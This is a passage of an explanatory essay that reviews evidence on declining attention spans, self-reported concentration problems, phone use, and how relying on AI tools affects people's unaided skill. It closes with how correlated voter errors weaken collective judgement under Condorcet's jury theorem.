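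Memory matters too, because a reader who has forgotten the eight accidents by the time the article mentions twelve cannot compare them. Short-term memory holds information for a few seconds, as when someone repeats a list of digits. Working memory holds it while the person uses it, for example to repeat the digits backwards. In their introduction, Andrzejewski and colleagues cite a 2017 meta-analysis by Wongupparaj and others as finding gains in short-term memory and losses in working memory. Their discussion cites the same work for gains in working memory, which is presumably a slip. Of the other studies they cite, one found no change in working memory and another found a decline. An American study also found lower scores on the early rounds of a word-learning test, which depend on attention and working memory. Of the abilities tested in the laboratory, working memory shows the most signs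 of decline, though the studies are few and disagree.

Psychologists have better tests of sustained attention than the d2. In a continuous performance test, people watch a stream of images or letters and respond only to certain ones, and their lapses show how well they stay focused. An annual test of this kind on a random sample of the population would settle much of the argument. *Have Attention Spans Been Declining?*, an online essay, reports a search that found no such series of tests. It nonetheless puts the chance that individual attention spans have been declining at 65%, based on indirect evidence. Scientific American's article concludes that no convincing laboratory data show a loss of capacity. Both positions are reasonable, because nobody has collected the data that would decide between them. The nearest substitute is the OECD's finding that pupils do not tire faster during its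 tests than they used to.

### The goldfish figure

The best-known figure on attention spans has no known research behind it. A marketing report that Microsoft Canada published in 2015 put people's average attention span in 2013 at 8 seconds, against 12 in 2000 and 9 for a goldfish. Simon Maybin looked for the figure's origin in *Busting the attention span myth* (BBC, 2017) and found that Microsoft had taken it from a website called Statistic Brain, which listed the US National Center for Biotechnology Information and the Associated Press among its sources. Neither could find any record of research to support it. The goldfish comparison is also doubtful, since Scientific American reports that goldfish can remember some things for months.

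According to the online essay, Microsoft collected its own data by giving short computer tests to about 2,000 Canadians and recording the brain activity of another 112. About 31% of people aged 18 to 34 did well on sustained attention, compared with 35% of those over 55, and the two age groups did equally well at switching between tasks. Heavy users of social media did worse on sustained attention than light users. But because the study compared different people at one time, it cannot show that attention spans have fallen since 2000.

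A single average attention span for everybody would mean little, because how long people attend to something depends on what it is. The same person may leave a web page after eight seconds and watch a two-hour film that evening.

### Time on one screen

Gloria Mark, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, has spent two decades studying how office workers use their computers. In her 2023 book, she reports that in 2004 people spent an average of about 2.5 minutes on a screen before switching. The average was 75 seconds in 2012 and about 47 seconds between 2016 and 2021. Journalists usually present these figures as one continuous decline. Traverso (2026), for example, describes a drop from about 2.5 minutes to roughly 40 seconds in National Geographic.

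The first figure, Mark's rounded 2.5 minutes, comes from direct observation, while her later figures come from software that logs activity on the computer. For González and Mark's *Constant, Constant, Multi-tasking Craziness* (2004), a researcher sat behind 14 employees of a financial services company, one at a time, and wrote down the time to the second whenever they did something new. Mark says on the podcast How to Be Awesome at Your Job that her team began with stopwatches. The notes were later sorted into events, stretches in which neither the type of activity nor its content changed. Workers averaged 2 minutes 52 seconds on a PC before the next event or interruption, and 2 minutes 11 seconds on any device or paper document. Mark's 2.5 minutes lies between these two averages.

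Suppose an analyst spends three minutes writing an email about an invoice and opens the invoice twice to check a number. An observer might record one event of 180 seconds, while logging software would record five visits to two windows, averaging 36 seconds. This difference comes entirely from the method of measurement, and it is as large as the whole reported decline. Nobody knows how much of the decline arose in this way, because nobody seems to have run both methods on the same workers.

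The samples are small, and their averages depend heavily on which jobs they include. Among the 14 workers, software developers averaged 4 minutes at a stretch on a PC and managers just under 2. Mark's 75-second figure for 2012 probably comes from a study of 13 workers that she and Stephen Voida published that year. The later averages include one study of 20 developers and another of 50 office workers in various jobs.

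Mark's book gives the popular figure of 40 seconds as the median for 2016, meaning that half of all visits to a screen were shorter. The 2.5-minute figure is a mean, which is higher than the median when most visits are brief and a few are long. Comparing the two therefore also adds to the apparent fall.

The most recent logged averages, from 2016 to 2021, are the most comparable in the series. They stayed between 44 and 50 seconds, although short videos became popular in those years and the pandemic moved much office work into people's homes. Mark maintains that attention spans on screens have "measurably decreased". She may well be right about the direction, since workers now have far more messages and tabs to switch to than they had in 2004. But her figures cannot show how large the decrease was, and they give little sign that it is continuing.

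Switching has drawbacks even if it is not becoming more frequent. Mark finds that people who switch rapidly make more errors, take longer over each task and feel more stress. In the experiment reported in Mark and Voida's *A Pace Not Dictated by Electrons*, researchers cut off 13 workers' email for five working days. The workers changed windows less often and stayed longer in each one, which suggests that how often people switch depends heavily on what the office demands of them. The experiment is better evidence about causes than Mark's long series because the same software logged the same people with and without email.

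### How fast public topics fade

In *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (2019), Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues studied how long the public as a whole stays with a topic. The essay *Have Attention Spans Been Declining?* summarises their results. Hashtags stayed in Twitter's top 50 for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. Topics also generally rose and fell faster in the other data, which included phrases in books from 1900 to 2004, cinema releases, Google searches and comments on Reddit. Their peak popularity mostly did not change.

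Interest in a topic can fade faster without anyone concentrating less. If people lose interest in any story after reading ten posts about it, the story lasts two days when they see five posts a day and one day when they see ten. Each reader gives it the same amount of attention in both cases. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues explain their results in much the same way, citing the growing volume of content that people produce and consume.

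The finding still matters for democratic oversight, because a bill requiring companies to report AI accidents may spend months in committee, and its supporters need voters to care on the day of the vote. If public interest comes in shorter bursts, the timing of an accident or a news report matters more, and a company that wants to avoid regulation can more easily wait for interest to pass. But three years of hashtags are weak evidence for such a change, and the longer series cover books and films, from which we can infer little about how people follow legislation.

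### What people report about their own minds

The British survey asked people to compare their attention now with what it was in the past. Two thirds of respondents also believed that young people's attention spans had got worse. Two lines of research give good reason to doubt such comparisons.

In *Kids these days* (2019), Protzko and Schooler surveyed 3,458 American adults about young people. Those who scored well on an intelligence test were especially likely to think that children had become less intelligent, and well-read people were especially likely to think that children enjoyed reading less. Protzko and Schooler argue that adults notice other people's shortcomings most in areas where they do well themselves. Adults also remember the children of their own youth as more like their present selves than those children were. People who were falsely told that they were not well read saw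 less of a decline in children's reading.

*The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) reports that people in at least 60 countries believe others are less kind, honest and good than they used to be, and that people have told pollsters so for at least 70 years. Yet people's ratings of the behaviour of those around them at the time stayed about the same from decade to decade. Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that people perceive a decline because they hear mostly bad news about the present and forget the bad parts of the past faster than the good parts.

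These studies considerably weaken the British result, but they do not discredit every self-report. Mastroianni and Gilbert trusted repeated questions about the present more than questions about change. American surveys have repeatedly asked people about their present concentration, and the answers, unlike the ratings of morality, have got worse.

Since 2013, interviewers for a large telephone survey of Americans' health have asked whether people have serious difficulty concentrating, remembering or making decisions because of a physical, mental or emotional condition (Courtney-Long, Carroll and colleagues, *Prevalence of Disability and Disability Type Among Adults*, 2015). *Sharp rise in memory and thinking problems among US adults, study finds* (American Academy of Neurology, 2025), which covers more than 4.5 million responses, reports that the share of adults under 40 answering yes rose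 from 5.1% in 2013 to 9.7% in 2023, while the share among those aged 70 and over fell from 7.3% to 6.6%. These figures exclude people who reported a diagnosis of depression.

de Havenon, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Factors Associated With the Rising Trend in Self‐Reported Cognitive Disability*, extended the series by a year. The share among adults under 40 was 9.8% in 2024, so the rise may have stopped for now. With people who have had depression included, it went from 10.0% to 17.8%, or about 16 million people. Among those without depression, the rate was highest at ages 18 to 24, at 11.8%.

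The teenage survey that John Burn-Murdoch cites shows a similar pattern. Monitoring the Future, which University of Michigan researchers have run since 1975, asks American pupils in their last year of high school how often they have difficulty thinking, concentrating or learning new things. According to Burn-Murdoch, the share reporting such trouble was stable through the 1990s and 2000s and began to climb in the mid-2010s. The first clear rise in the health survey came in 2016. Pupils fill in a questionnaire, while adults in the health survey answer by telephone, so a quirk of one survey cannot account for both results.

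However, a change in what people count as a difficulty could explain both. De Havenon and colleagues list greater openness about mental health and more adult diagnoses of autism and ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder) among the possible reasons. Such a change is quite likely to matter because the health survey requires respondents to attribute their trouble to a condition. Someone who saw poor concentration as a personal failing in 2013 might have answered no then, but yes after reading about ADHD.

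The people who report difficulty have also changed. Among those under 40 without depression, the share who smoked fell from 28.7% in 2013 to 14.1% in 2024, and the share in work rose from 55.6% to 65.1%. Reported difficulty grew by about 40% among adults with household incomes below $35,000 and more than doubled, from a low level, among those above $75,000. These changes partly follow trends in the whole population, such as the decline of smoking, but they would also be expected if people with milder problems had begun to report them.

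De Havenon and colleagues reply that a general change in how people answer should have raised reports of every kind of disability, whereas young adults' reports of trouble walking fell slightly and those of trouble washing or dressing stayed level. That is a fair point, but reports of serious difficulty seeing rose by 57% in the same age group, and of difficulty hearing by 39% in eight years. Young Americans' eyesight is unlikely to have deteriorated so fast. A looser standard for what counts as serious could explain part of the increase on all three questions.

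Real distress probably explains another part of the rise in reported difficulty. The share of adults under 40 who had ever had a diagnosis of depression rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, and stress and low mood both make it harder to concentrate. Reported difficulty still rose, though at a lower level (2.8% to 5.2%), when the researchers also excluded everyone who had had a single day of poor mental health in the past month. Long COVID cannot have started the trend, which began before the pandemic. The survey does not include a test, so these results do not establish that young adults would do worse on one.

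### Short videos and phones

Most research on the effect of phones compares people who use them a lot with people who use them less. The largest recent synthesis, *Feeds, feelings, and focus* (2025), combines 71 studies of short videos, such as those on TikTok, with 98,299 participants. Heavier use went with poorer attention (a correlation of −0.38) and poorer inhibitory control, the ability to resist an impulse (−0.41). The first correlation means that use and attention share about 14% of their variation. *Short video addiction and its impact on cognitive functioning* (Mona, Roshith and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 studies of young people and also found that attention and self-control were the abilities most affected.

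Brown (2025), in *Study: Short-Form Video Isn't Rotting Your Brain* in the American magazine Reason, points out that the results on cognition come from only 14 of the 71 studies, all of them Chinese. The strength of the link also depends on how researchers measured video use. For cognition as a whole, the correlation was −0.55 with emotional attachment to the apps and −0.37 with addictive use, but only −0.20 with time spent watching. Brown argues that if videos wore down attention, time should matter most. It seems at least as likely that people with poor self-control get hooked more easily.

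Brown's argument is good but not conclusive. People are bad at estimating how long they spend on their phones, and these errors weaken any correlation with time spent. Also, video addiction scales usually include questions about failing to stop or cut down, which are close to questions about self-control. A correlation between addiction and poor self-control is therefore partly built into the measures. Education Next, an American education magazine, reports an equally modest link between children's total screen time and poor regulation of attention, which has the same problem of cause and effect.

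Experiments avoid that problem. Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, recruited 467 iPhone users in the United States and Canada who agreed to block the internet on their phones for two weeks. They could still call and text, and go online on a computer. The researchers randomly assigned half to start at once and the others to start two weeks later, serving as a comparison group in the meantime.

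Participants took a five-minute continuous performance test before and after each period. Photographs of cities and mountains faded into one another, and participants had to press a key for each city (90% of the photographs) but not for mountains. The average accuracy score rose from 2.75 to 2.91 in the group that blocked the internet first and fell from 2.85 to 2.81 in the waiting group. The waiting group's score rose to 3.00 after it blocked the internet in turn.

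Castelo and colleagues report the combined gain as an effect size of 0.23, which is the average change divided by the spread of the changes. Over the first two weeks, the group that blocked the internet gained 0.16 points and the waiting group lost 0.04, a difference of 0.20. That is about a quarter of the standard deviation of scores between people, by a rough calculation from the published margins. The researchers liken the gain to reversing ten years of ageing. The waiting group did not improve on its second attempt, so practice cannot explain the gain.

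Only 119 of the 467 participants, about a quarter, kept the block on for at least 10 of the agreed 14 days. The main estimates include everyone who completed all the tests, whether or not they complied. The gain in attention was hardly larger among those who complied (0.26), although one would expect a clear difference if the blocking itself were responsible. Average phone use did drop by half in the first group, from 314 to 161 minutes a day, so many people who broke the rules may still have cut back.

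Expectations could also have contributed to the gain. Participants knew that the study was about the effects of smartphones, and 83% were keen to use theirs less. Someone who has just given up the internet for two weeks may try harder on a test of concentration. The researchers found that changes in sleep, social life and use of time helped to explain the improvement in participants' mood, but not the gain in concentration. The effect is probably smaller in a population that includes people who are happy with their phones.

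Earlier experiments are smaller or less consistent. In *Effects of Individual Differences in Blocking Workplace Distractions*, Mark, Czerwinski and Iqbal (2018) had 32 office workers block online distractions for a week. The workers rated their focus higher, but this finding is based on self-reports. *Phone in the Room, Mind on the Roam* describes experiments on whether a phone lying untouched on a desk impairs thinking. Some found that it does, and others found no effect.

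The trial by Castelo and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the laboratory record if phones harm everyone. Nine in ten American adults now own a smartphone, and hardly anyone did in 2007. If constant internet access lowered each owner's attention by a quarter of an SD, adults' scores on concentration tests should have fallen visibly by 2021, but d2 scores did not. The trial used a different test, and the d2 samples are mostly European, but a more likely explanation is that constant access harms only a minority of heavy users, or has an effect only when the phone is within reach.

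### Capacity and use

Adults' ability to concentrate for a few minutes appears to have changed little or not at all. Working memory may have declined, and nobody has tracked concentration over half an hour or more, which reading a long report requires. The studies could therefore have missed a small loss, but not a collapse, at least among the adults who volunteer for them. The data on children are thinner. The American Federation of Teachers' *Ask the Cognitive Scientist* column calls the evidence of a decline weak and raises the possibility that pupils can still pay attention but choose not to.

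How people use their attention has probably changed more than their ability to concentrate. Office workers switch screens very often, and probably more than they did twenty years ago, given the spread of phones and messages. More young Americans say they have serious trouble concentrating, and some of them surely do. In trials, people who gave up email or mobile internet improved within days or weeks, which would be surprising if years of phone use had done lasting damage. Paying people for accuracy also reduces their lapses on attention tests, according to Scientific American. So a voter who skims an article on an AI bill could most likely read it properly, given a reason to and a quiet half hour.

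Regulators may be affected as well as voters. Their jobs give them a reason to concentrate, but so did the jobs of the workers Mark followed. An official who has to find the weak point in a developer's two-hundred-page safety report may be interrupted as often as a financial analyst.

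## What using AI does to unaided skill

A regulator's analyst who doesn't have time to read a two-hundred-page safety report carefully can now ask a chatbot to list the report's weak points. The resulting memo may well be better than one based on a hurried reading, but the analyst might become worse at reading the next report alone. Researchers have begun to test for this loss of skill by measuring unaided performance, meaning what a person can do once an AI tool is taken away.

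Most of the declines in test scores began years before chatbots reached the public in late 2022, so chatbots cannot have caused them. The OECD's latest tests of adults came too early to show much effect. Only the fall in PISA scores between 2022 and 2025 came late enough for chatbots to have contributed. It therefore makes sense to treat AI as a separate, newer influence that could add to the older declines or offset them.

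### How handing over a task could weaken a skill

Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to a tool, as people do when they write a shopping list or use a calculator. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, cite earlier research in which offloading improved people's results while they had the tool but could leave them worse off without it.

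An analyst who starts by asking a chatbot for summaries gets less practice at comparing chapters and looking for gaps, because the chatbot does both. People may also put in less effort. Liu and colleagues suggest that once people have seen a task finished in seconds, doing it alone feels harder, so they are more likely to hand over the next one. People who never struggle through a task alone also don't find out that they could have managed it.

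After months of having a chatbot write summaries, an analyst may get worse at writing them, and a recruit who has always had a chatbot may never learn how. Either of them will then struggle to notice the chatbot's mistakes, because checking a summary takes much the same skill as writing one. The problem may go unnoticed, since their memos stay good as long as the chatbot's answers do.

Some researchers think chatbots pose more of a risk to unaided skill than calculators did. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun et al., 2026) borrows the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with hardly any checking. A pupil with a calculator still has to decide what to multiply, but pasting a word problem into a chatbot and copying the result skips that reasoning too.

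The story is plausible, but any step in it could be wrong. The analyst might spend the saved time on the hardest chapter, or learn by asking the chatbot to explain its points.

### Taking the AI away

In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues recruited 354 Americans online and paid them a fixed fee to work through 15 fraction problems. Just over half had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given the assistant every problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and since they knew there was no penalty for wrong answers, the researchers counted skipping as giving up.

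People who had used the AI solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%. The control group, which had worked alone throughout, solved 74% and skipped 11%.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is not quite fair. To exclude people who could not do fractions, they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but almost anyone could pass with the AI's help. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. If the same share of the AI group could not do fractions, and those who were not removed got all three final problems wrong, the rest of the group would have averaged about 75%, and the gap would disappear.

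The second experiment, with 667 people, solved this problem by testing everyone on three easy fractions before the AI appeared. The control group also had a sidebar, which showed worked solutions to those three fractions and disappeared when the AI did. The gap between the groups shrank to about 0.2 SD, with the AI group solving 71% of problems and the control group 77%. The AI group skipped 10% and the control group 7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

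A third experiment gave 201 people reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance test. Those who had used AI answered 76% of the final questions correctly and skipped 8%, while the control group answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%. The researchers counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the text in that time. Such skipping is close to what the OECD calls hasty reading.

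In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. This difference does not show that answers do harm and hints do not, because the groups must have differed from the start in ways that three easy questions did not reveal. The 12% who said they had not used the AI at all solved 89%, far more than the control group, although they had practised in much the same way. Those who asked for answers may have been less keen all along. The six-point gap between everyone offered AI and everyone not offered it is a safer measure of AI's effect.

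The gap is probably not lost skill, since people don't forget how to do fractions in ten minutes. More likely, the AI group put in less effort and missed practice that the control group got. Some people may also have resented losing the tool. Participants had nothing at stake, so the experiments measured something closer to how well people usually perform than to how well they can perform.

### A trial in classrooms

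Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran a trial at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023 (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes took part, and they had more reason to try because their marks counted towards their grades (Dolan, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, 2026). In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a mathematics topic, the pupils practised, and then they sat an exam on similar problems without laptops or notes.

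Whole classes were randomly assigned to one of three ways of practising. Some used only their textbooks and notes, and others had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4. The rest had a version with guardrails that teachers helped design, which gave hints instead of answers.

Pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those with textbooks, but 17% lower in the exam. These are relative changes, so if the textbook pupils had averaged 60 out of 100 in the exam, the chatbot pupils would have averaged about 50. Guardrails prevented this harm but brought no extra learning. Pupils who had them scored 127% higher in practice than the textbook pupils and about the same in the exam, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine.

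The trial cannot show which part of the design prevented the harm. The version with guardrails withheld answers, but the researchers had also given it correct solutions. The plain chatbot had none and was right only about half the time. According to The Hechinger Report, an American education news site, its method was wrong in 42% of cases and its arithmetic in 8%. Many pupils copied the mistakes. Chatbots have become much better at school mathematics since 2023, so the harm from wrong answers should have shrunk. Some harm probably remains, because people in Liu and colleagues' experiments did worse afterwards even though their assistant had the right answers.

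Pupils who used the plain chatbot thought they had learned as much as the others, and those who used the one with guardrails overestimated how well they had done in the exam (Dolan). People who cannot tell that they are learning less have no reason to change how they use the tool.

### Millions of homework problems

Rismanchian and colleagues looked for the same effect outside experiments, in ten years of records from ALEKS, an American mathematics platform with more than four million students a year. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot, but a graph problem requires them to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. If students were using chatbots, the time they spent on word problems should have started to fall relative to graph problems after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

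In 3.2 million records, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems over eleven quarters. The fall was 31.3% in high school and 9% in middle school, and ten-year-olds showed no change. A second dataset contains 12.2 million response times from a test that places new college students in mathematics courses. Students who took it without supervision got faster on word problems, while supervised students did not. This difference is hard to explain by anything other than AI.

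There is less evidence on learning. On supervised placement tests, the odds of a right answer to a word problem (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If students had been getting 60% of word problems right, they would now get about 53%. This estimate is based on only 6,698 answers, and the true fall could be anywhere from 2% to 44%. On unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, presumably because students were getting answers from chatbots.

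Rismanchian and colleagues say they know of no explanation other than AI that would predict this whole pattern. But two developments together could produce the opposite results on the two kinds of test even if AI harmed no one's learning. Teenagers' reading was getting worse in these years, which would hurt them more on word problems than on graphs. Students could also use chatbots on unsupervised tests, whether or not they had learned less beforehand.

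The researchers also never observed anyone using AI, and they tracked the study time of one group of students but analysed the tests of another. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. The study is strong evidence that many students now have AI do their practice, but weaker evidence of how much skill they lose as a result.

### Doctors who already had the skill

Using AI may keep pupils from building a skill, but it could also cause experts to lose skills they already have, which researchers call deskilling. Deskilling has long been a worry in medicine, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, identifies direct evidence of it in only one study.

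In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks through the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now flag suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres carried out without the software, in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and in 22.4% of 648 after. Allowing for chance, the drop could be as small as 1.6 percentage points or as large as 10.5.

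This was not a randomised trial, and the review lists the season and a change in the mix of patients as possible explanations. If, for instance, doctors had begun to use the software for the patients most likely to have adenomas, they would have found fewer in the rest without getting any worse. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a fifth of their detection rate, so a lapse in vigilance seems more likely than a loss of skill, though it would still matter to the patients.

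Other doctors read the evidence differently. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* treats a study by Okumura and colleagues as reassuring about the colonoscopy software. It is also unclear how much the software helps. The trial *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* cites randomised trials in which detection improved, but also more recent studies of everyday practice that cast doubt on the benefit. If the benefit is small, even a modest loss of unaided skill could outweigh it.

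### What PISA shows about pupils who use AI

PISA first included questions about chatbots in 2025, and news reports emphasized different results. The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026) reports that pupils who never or almost never had AI draft their written assignments scored 509 in science, compared with 481 for those who did so almost daily. In Fortune's *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down*, Hong (2026) stresses that pupils who used AI once or twice a week did about as well as those who did not use it.

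Both are right, because they refer to different uses. Pupils who use AI for specific tasks (summarising a text, drafting an assignment or doing first research on a topic) score about 20 points (about 0.2 SD) lower in science than pupils who don't. The questionnaire also asked about using AI more generally "to help me learn", which 46% of pupils in OECD countries do at least weekly. After allowing for family background, these weekly users score about the same as non-users. Daily users score lower, as do pupils who use it twice a month or less.

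That last result is a reason to doubt that AI caused the gaps. The OECD's *Student school life and beyond* reports that pupils who had AI summarise texts or do research only once or twice a year also scored lower than those who did so every week or month. Using a chatbot twice a year is very unlikely to harm a pupil's science skills, so the gaps must partly reflect which pupils choose to use AI, and how. Some may turn to it because they find schoolwork hard. Non-users also say they ask for help more readily than occasional users do, and a pupil who asks a teacher may not need a chatbot. Family wealth does not explain the gaps, since non-users tend to come from poorer homes.

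The average science score is another reason for doubt. Only 14% of pupils in OECD countries say they never or almost never use AI for any of these purposes, and in 2022 almost nobody could have used it. If AI had lowered the scores of half of all pupils by 20 points, the average should have fallen by 10 between 2022 and 2025, but it did not change significantly. Something else could have offset the loss, but it is more likely that AI had a smaller effect or none. Reading scores did fall in those years, and AI may have contributed, though the decline began long before.

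Pupils who use AI at least weekly to help them learn, and whose lessons include judging the quality of its output, score slightly higher in science than non-users. Schools offer such lessons more often to better-off pupils, so the lessons may not be the cause of the higher scores.

### From one session to a lasting loss

These studies imply a lasting decline across a population only if the harm lasts beyond the day, it builds up with use, and people do not make up for it elsewhere. Nobody has shown any of this. Liu and colleagues' participants used AI for about ten minutes and took the test immediately afterwards. The Turkish pupils sat their exams straight after practising. Budzyń and colleagues followed doctors for longer, but their comparison cannot show whether detection would recover if the doctors stopped using the software. Office workers who lost their email for a week soon switched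 screens less often, so habits, at least, can change back quickly.

*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, finds no significant difference between shorter and longer periods of use. This is weak evidence against an effect that builds steadily over time, though the studies may have been too few or too short to detect one.

The best precedent for a lasting loss of skill is the decline in Norwegian conscripts' arithmetic, which some researchers link to digital tools. Over the same period, conscripts' scores on matrix puzzles, which test reasoning, held steady. So a population can probably lose a skill it hands over to tools without losing its general ability to reason. That is reassuring only if people keep doing their own reasoning, which Rismanchian and colleagues doubt.

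As a rough calculation, suppose 40% of adults use AI mainly to get answers, and each permanently loses 0.2 SD, the size of the gap in Liu and colleagues' second experiment. The population average would fall by 0.08 SD, or just over one IQ point. That is less than a third of what OECD pupils lost in reading between 2015 and 2025, and national tests could easily miss it. The loss could become much larger if it grew with each year of use, but the experiments give no basis for estimating that.

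AI can also improve learning. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a 2024 experiment with 274 people, compared mathematics help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, and no help. Scores rose by 17% with ChatGPT's help and by under 2% with no help. The tutors' help produced smaller gains than ChatGPT's, but the difference could be due to chance. The results may differ from those of the Turkish trial partly because the Turkish pupils without AI had textbooks and notes.

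*Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* describes an AI mentor for disadvantaged pupils that was not allowed to give answers. The mentor supported their ability to plan and manage their own learning. Digital Watch's *OECD says generative AI reshapes education with mixed results* similarly reports that, in a wider review, tools based on learning research do better than general chatbots.

These results make it hard to argue that AI inherently harms learning. But most people use general chatbots, which let them ask for the answer. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61% of the AI group did so even though they gained nothing by it. Adults at work have even less reason to choose a tool that gives hints instead of answers, and employers who want work done quickly are unlikely to pay for one. The benefits of AI tools were first explored in industry, mainly as productivity gains, according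 to a review of research on AI and learning (Microsoft, 2025).

### How much an overseer must still understand

Some loss of unaided skill, such as the ability to do long division, may not matter, and an analyst who writes better memos with AI than without it may serve the public well. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a limit to acceptable loss, the "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", which is the minimum understanding of a task that a person must keep to oversee an AI system doing it. They distinguish this from deskilling, since overseers need not be able to do the whole job by hand. A software developer can forget a programming language's exact syntax but must still be able to reason about how the program could fail.

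Lin and colleagues break this minimum into three abilities. In the example of the invented AI bill, suppose a legislator's adviser asks a chatbot whether the neighbouring state's law worked, and it replies that the law failed because accidents rose by half. The adviser needs to be able to test that claim, for example by asking whether a reporting law would raise the number of recorded accidents anyway. The adviser also needs to be able to rebuild the argument without the chatbot, using the rise from eight accidents to twelve and what changed in between. Finally, the adviser needs to recognise when the evidence cannot settle the question and someone should look for more.

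Lin and colleagues argue that oversight fails suddenly. While the AI's answers are good, an adviser who has lost the abilities needed to oversee it does as well as one who has kept them, and the difference appears only when something unusual happens. More accurate AI would not remove the danger, because people get little practice at catching rare mistakes. Lin and colleagues therefore want institutions to test overseers periodically with the AI switched off, for instance by planting errors in medical records for doctors to find. If overseers fail, they say, the institution should change how they use the AI, narrow their role, or give the responsibility to someone who can handle it.

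The paper contains no experiment and no method for calculating where the threshold lies. The idea that oversight collapses at a certain point, instead of getting gradually worse, is a conjecture. The studies of pupils and doctors cannot confirm or refute it because they report averages, which could fall smoothly even if individuals failed suddenly. But the proposal for drills does not depend on it. Testing people without the tool is useful even if their skill declines slowly, and it would produce the long-term data on professionals that researchers now lack. Such testing would be harder to apply to voters, whom nobody can require to take a test.

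The International AI Safety Report 2026, a research review by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, discusses the same danger under "human autonomy," meaning people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. The experts conclude that early evidence suggests relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking. They also warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny, which can affect even people whose skills are intact.

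## How individual skill turns into collective judgement

Lin and colleagues' minimum level of understanding applies to individual overseers. Voters decide together, and a group can be right far more often than any of its members. If people lose skill, the harm to their collective decisions therefore depends on how their judgements combine, and above all on whether they make the same mistakes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

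In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, set out what political theorists now call the jury theorem. The theorem applies to a group voting between two options, one of which is correct. Each member has the same chance, better than one half, of picking the correct option. The members' errors are independent, meaning one person's mistake does not make anyone else's more likely. Under these assumptions, a majority is more likely to be right than a single member, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

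If voters judge independently and each is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the majority may still be wrong among ten voters but is nearly always right among a thousand.

Suppose 1,001 people vote in a referendum on the invented AI bill, which would make companies report serious accidents. If passing it is the better choice and each voter has a 0.55 chance of choosing correctly, the number of correct votes averages 1,001 × 0.55, or about 551, with a standard deviation of √(1,001 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 15.7. A majority needs 501 votes, so the average is about 50 votes, or 3.2 standard deviations, above the halfway line. Results that far below average occur less than once in a thousand times, so the majority is right over 99.9% of the time.

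If each voter's chance of being right is only 0.52, the average number of correct votes is about 521, which is 1.27 SD above half the votes, and the majority is right about 90% of the time. If each voter's chance is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. At 0.48, the majority is right only 10% of the time.

Real electorates have millions of voters. If a million people vote independently and each has a 0.51 chance of being right, the majority is almost certain to be right. On this reasoning, a public could lose much of its skill without making noticeably worse decisions, as long as the average voter was still slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

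The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) rejects the idea that huge electorates are infallible. The theorem rests on strong assumptions, including that a correct option exists. Whether mandatory reporting makes AI safer has a right answer, but whether the extra safety is worth the cost to companies depends partly on what people value, and voters can disagree about that without anyone being wrong. The assumption that fails most often is that voters' judgements are independent of one another.

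### When voters make the same mistakes

Although a secret ballot stops voters copying each other, their errors are not independent, because they have read the same reports and seen the same advertisements. If a widely shared article presents the rise from eight accidents to twelve as proof that the law failed, thousands of readers will make the same mistake. Errors that many people make in the same direction for the same reason are called correlated errors.

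A correlation between voters shrinks the number of independent judgements in an electorate:

effective voters = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

With 1,001 voters and a correlation of 0.05 between any two of them, the effective number of independent voters is 1,001 / 51, or just under 20. Adding more voters hardly helps, since this number cannot exceed 1 / 0.05, or 20. At that correlation, a country of fifty million people would judge the bill about as reliably as 20 people who had each thought about it alone.

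To find how often the majority is right, one can treat the electorate as if it had only that many members. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which applies the method to groups of AI agents, gives the approximation:

chance of a correct majority ≈ Φ((p − 0.5) / √(p × (1 − p) / effective voters))

Here p is each voter's chance of being right, and Φ converts a distance in standard deviations (SD) into a probability on the bell curve. With 20 effective voters and p = 0.55, the square root is 0.111, the distance is 0.05 / 0.111 = 0.45 SD, and the majority has a 67% chance of being right. With p = 0.52, the distance is 0.02 / 0.112 = 0.18 SD and the chance is 57%.

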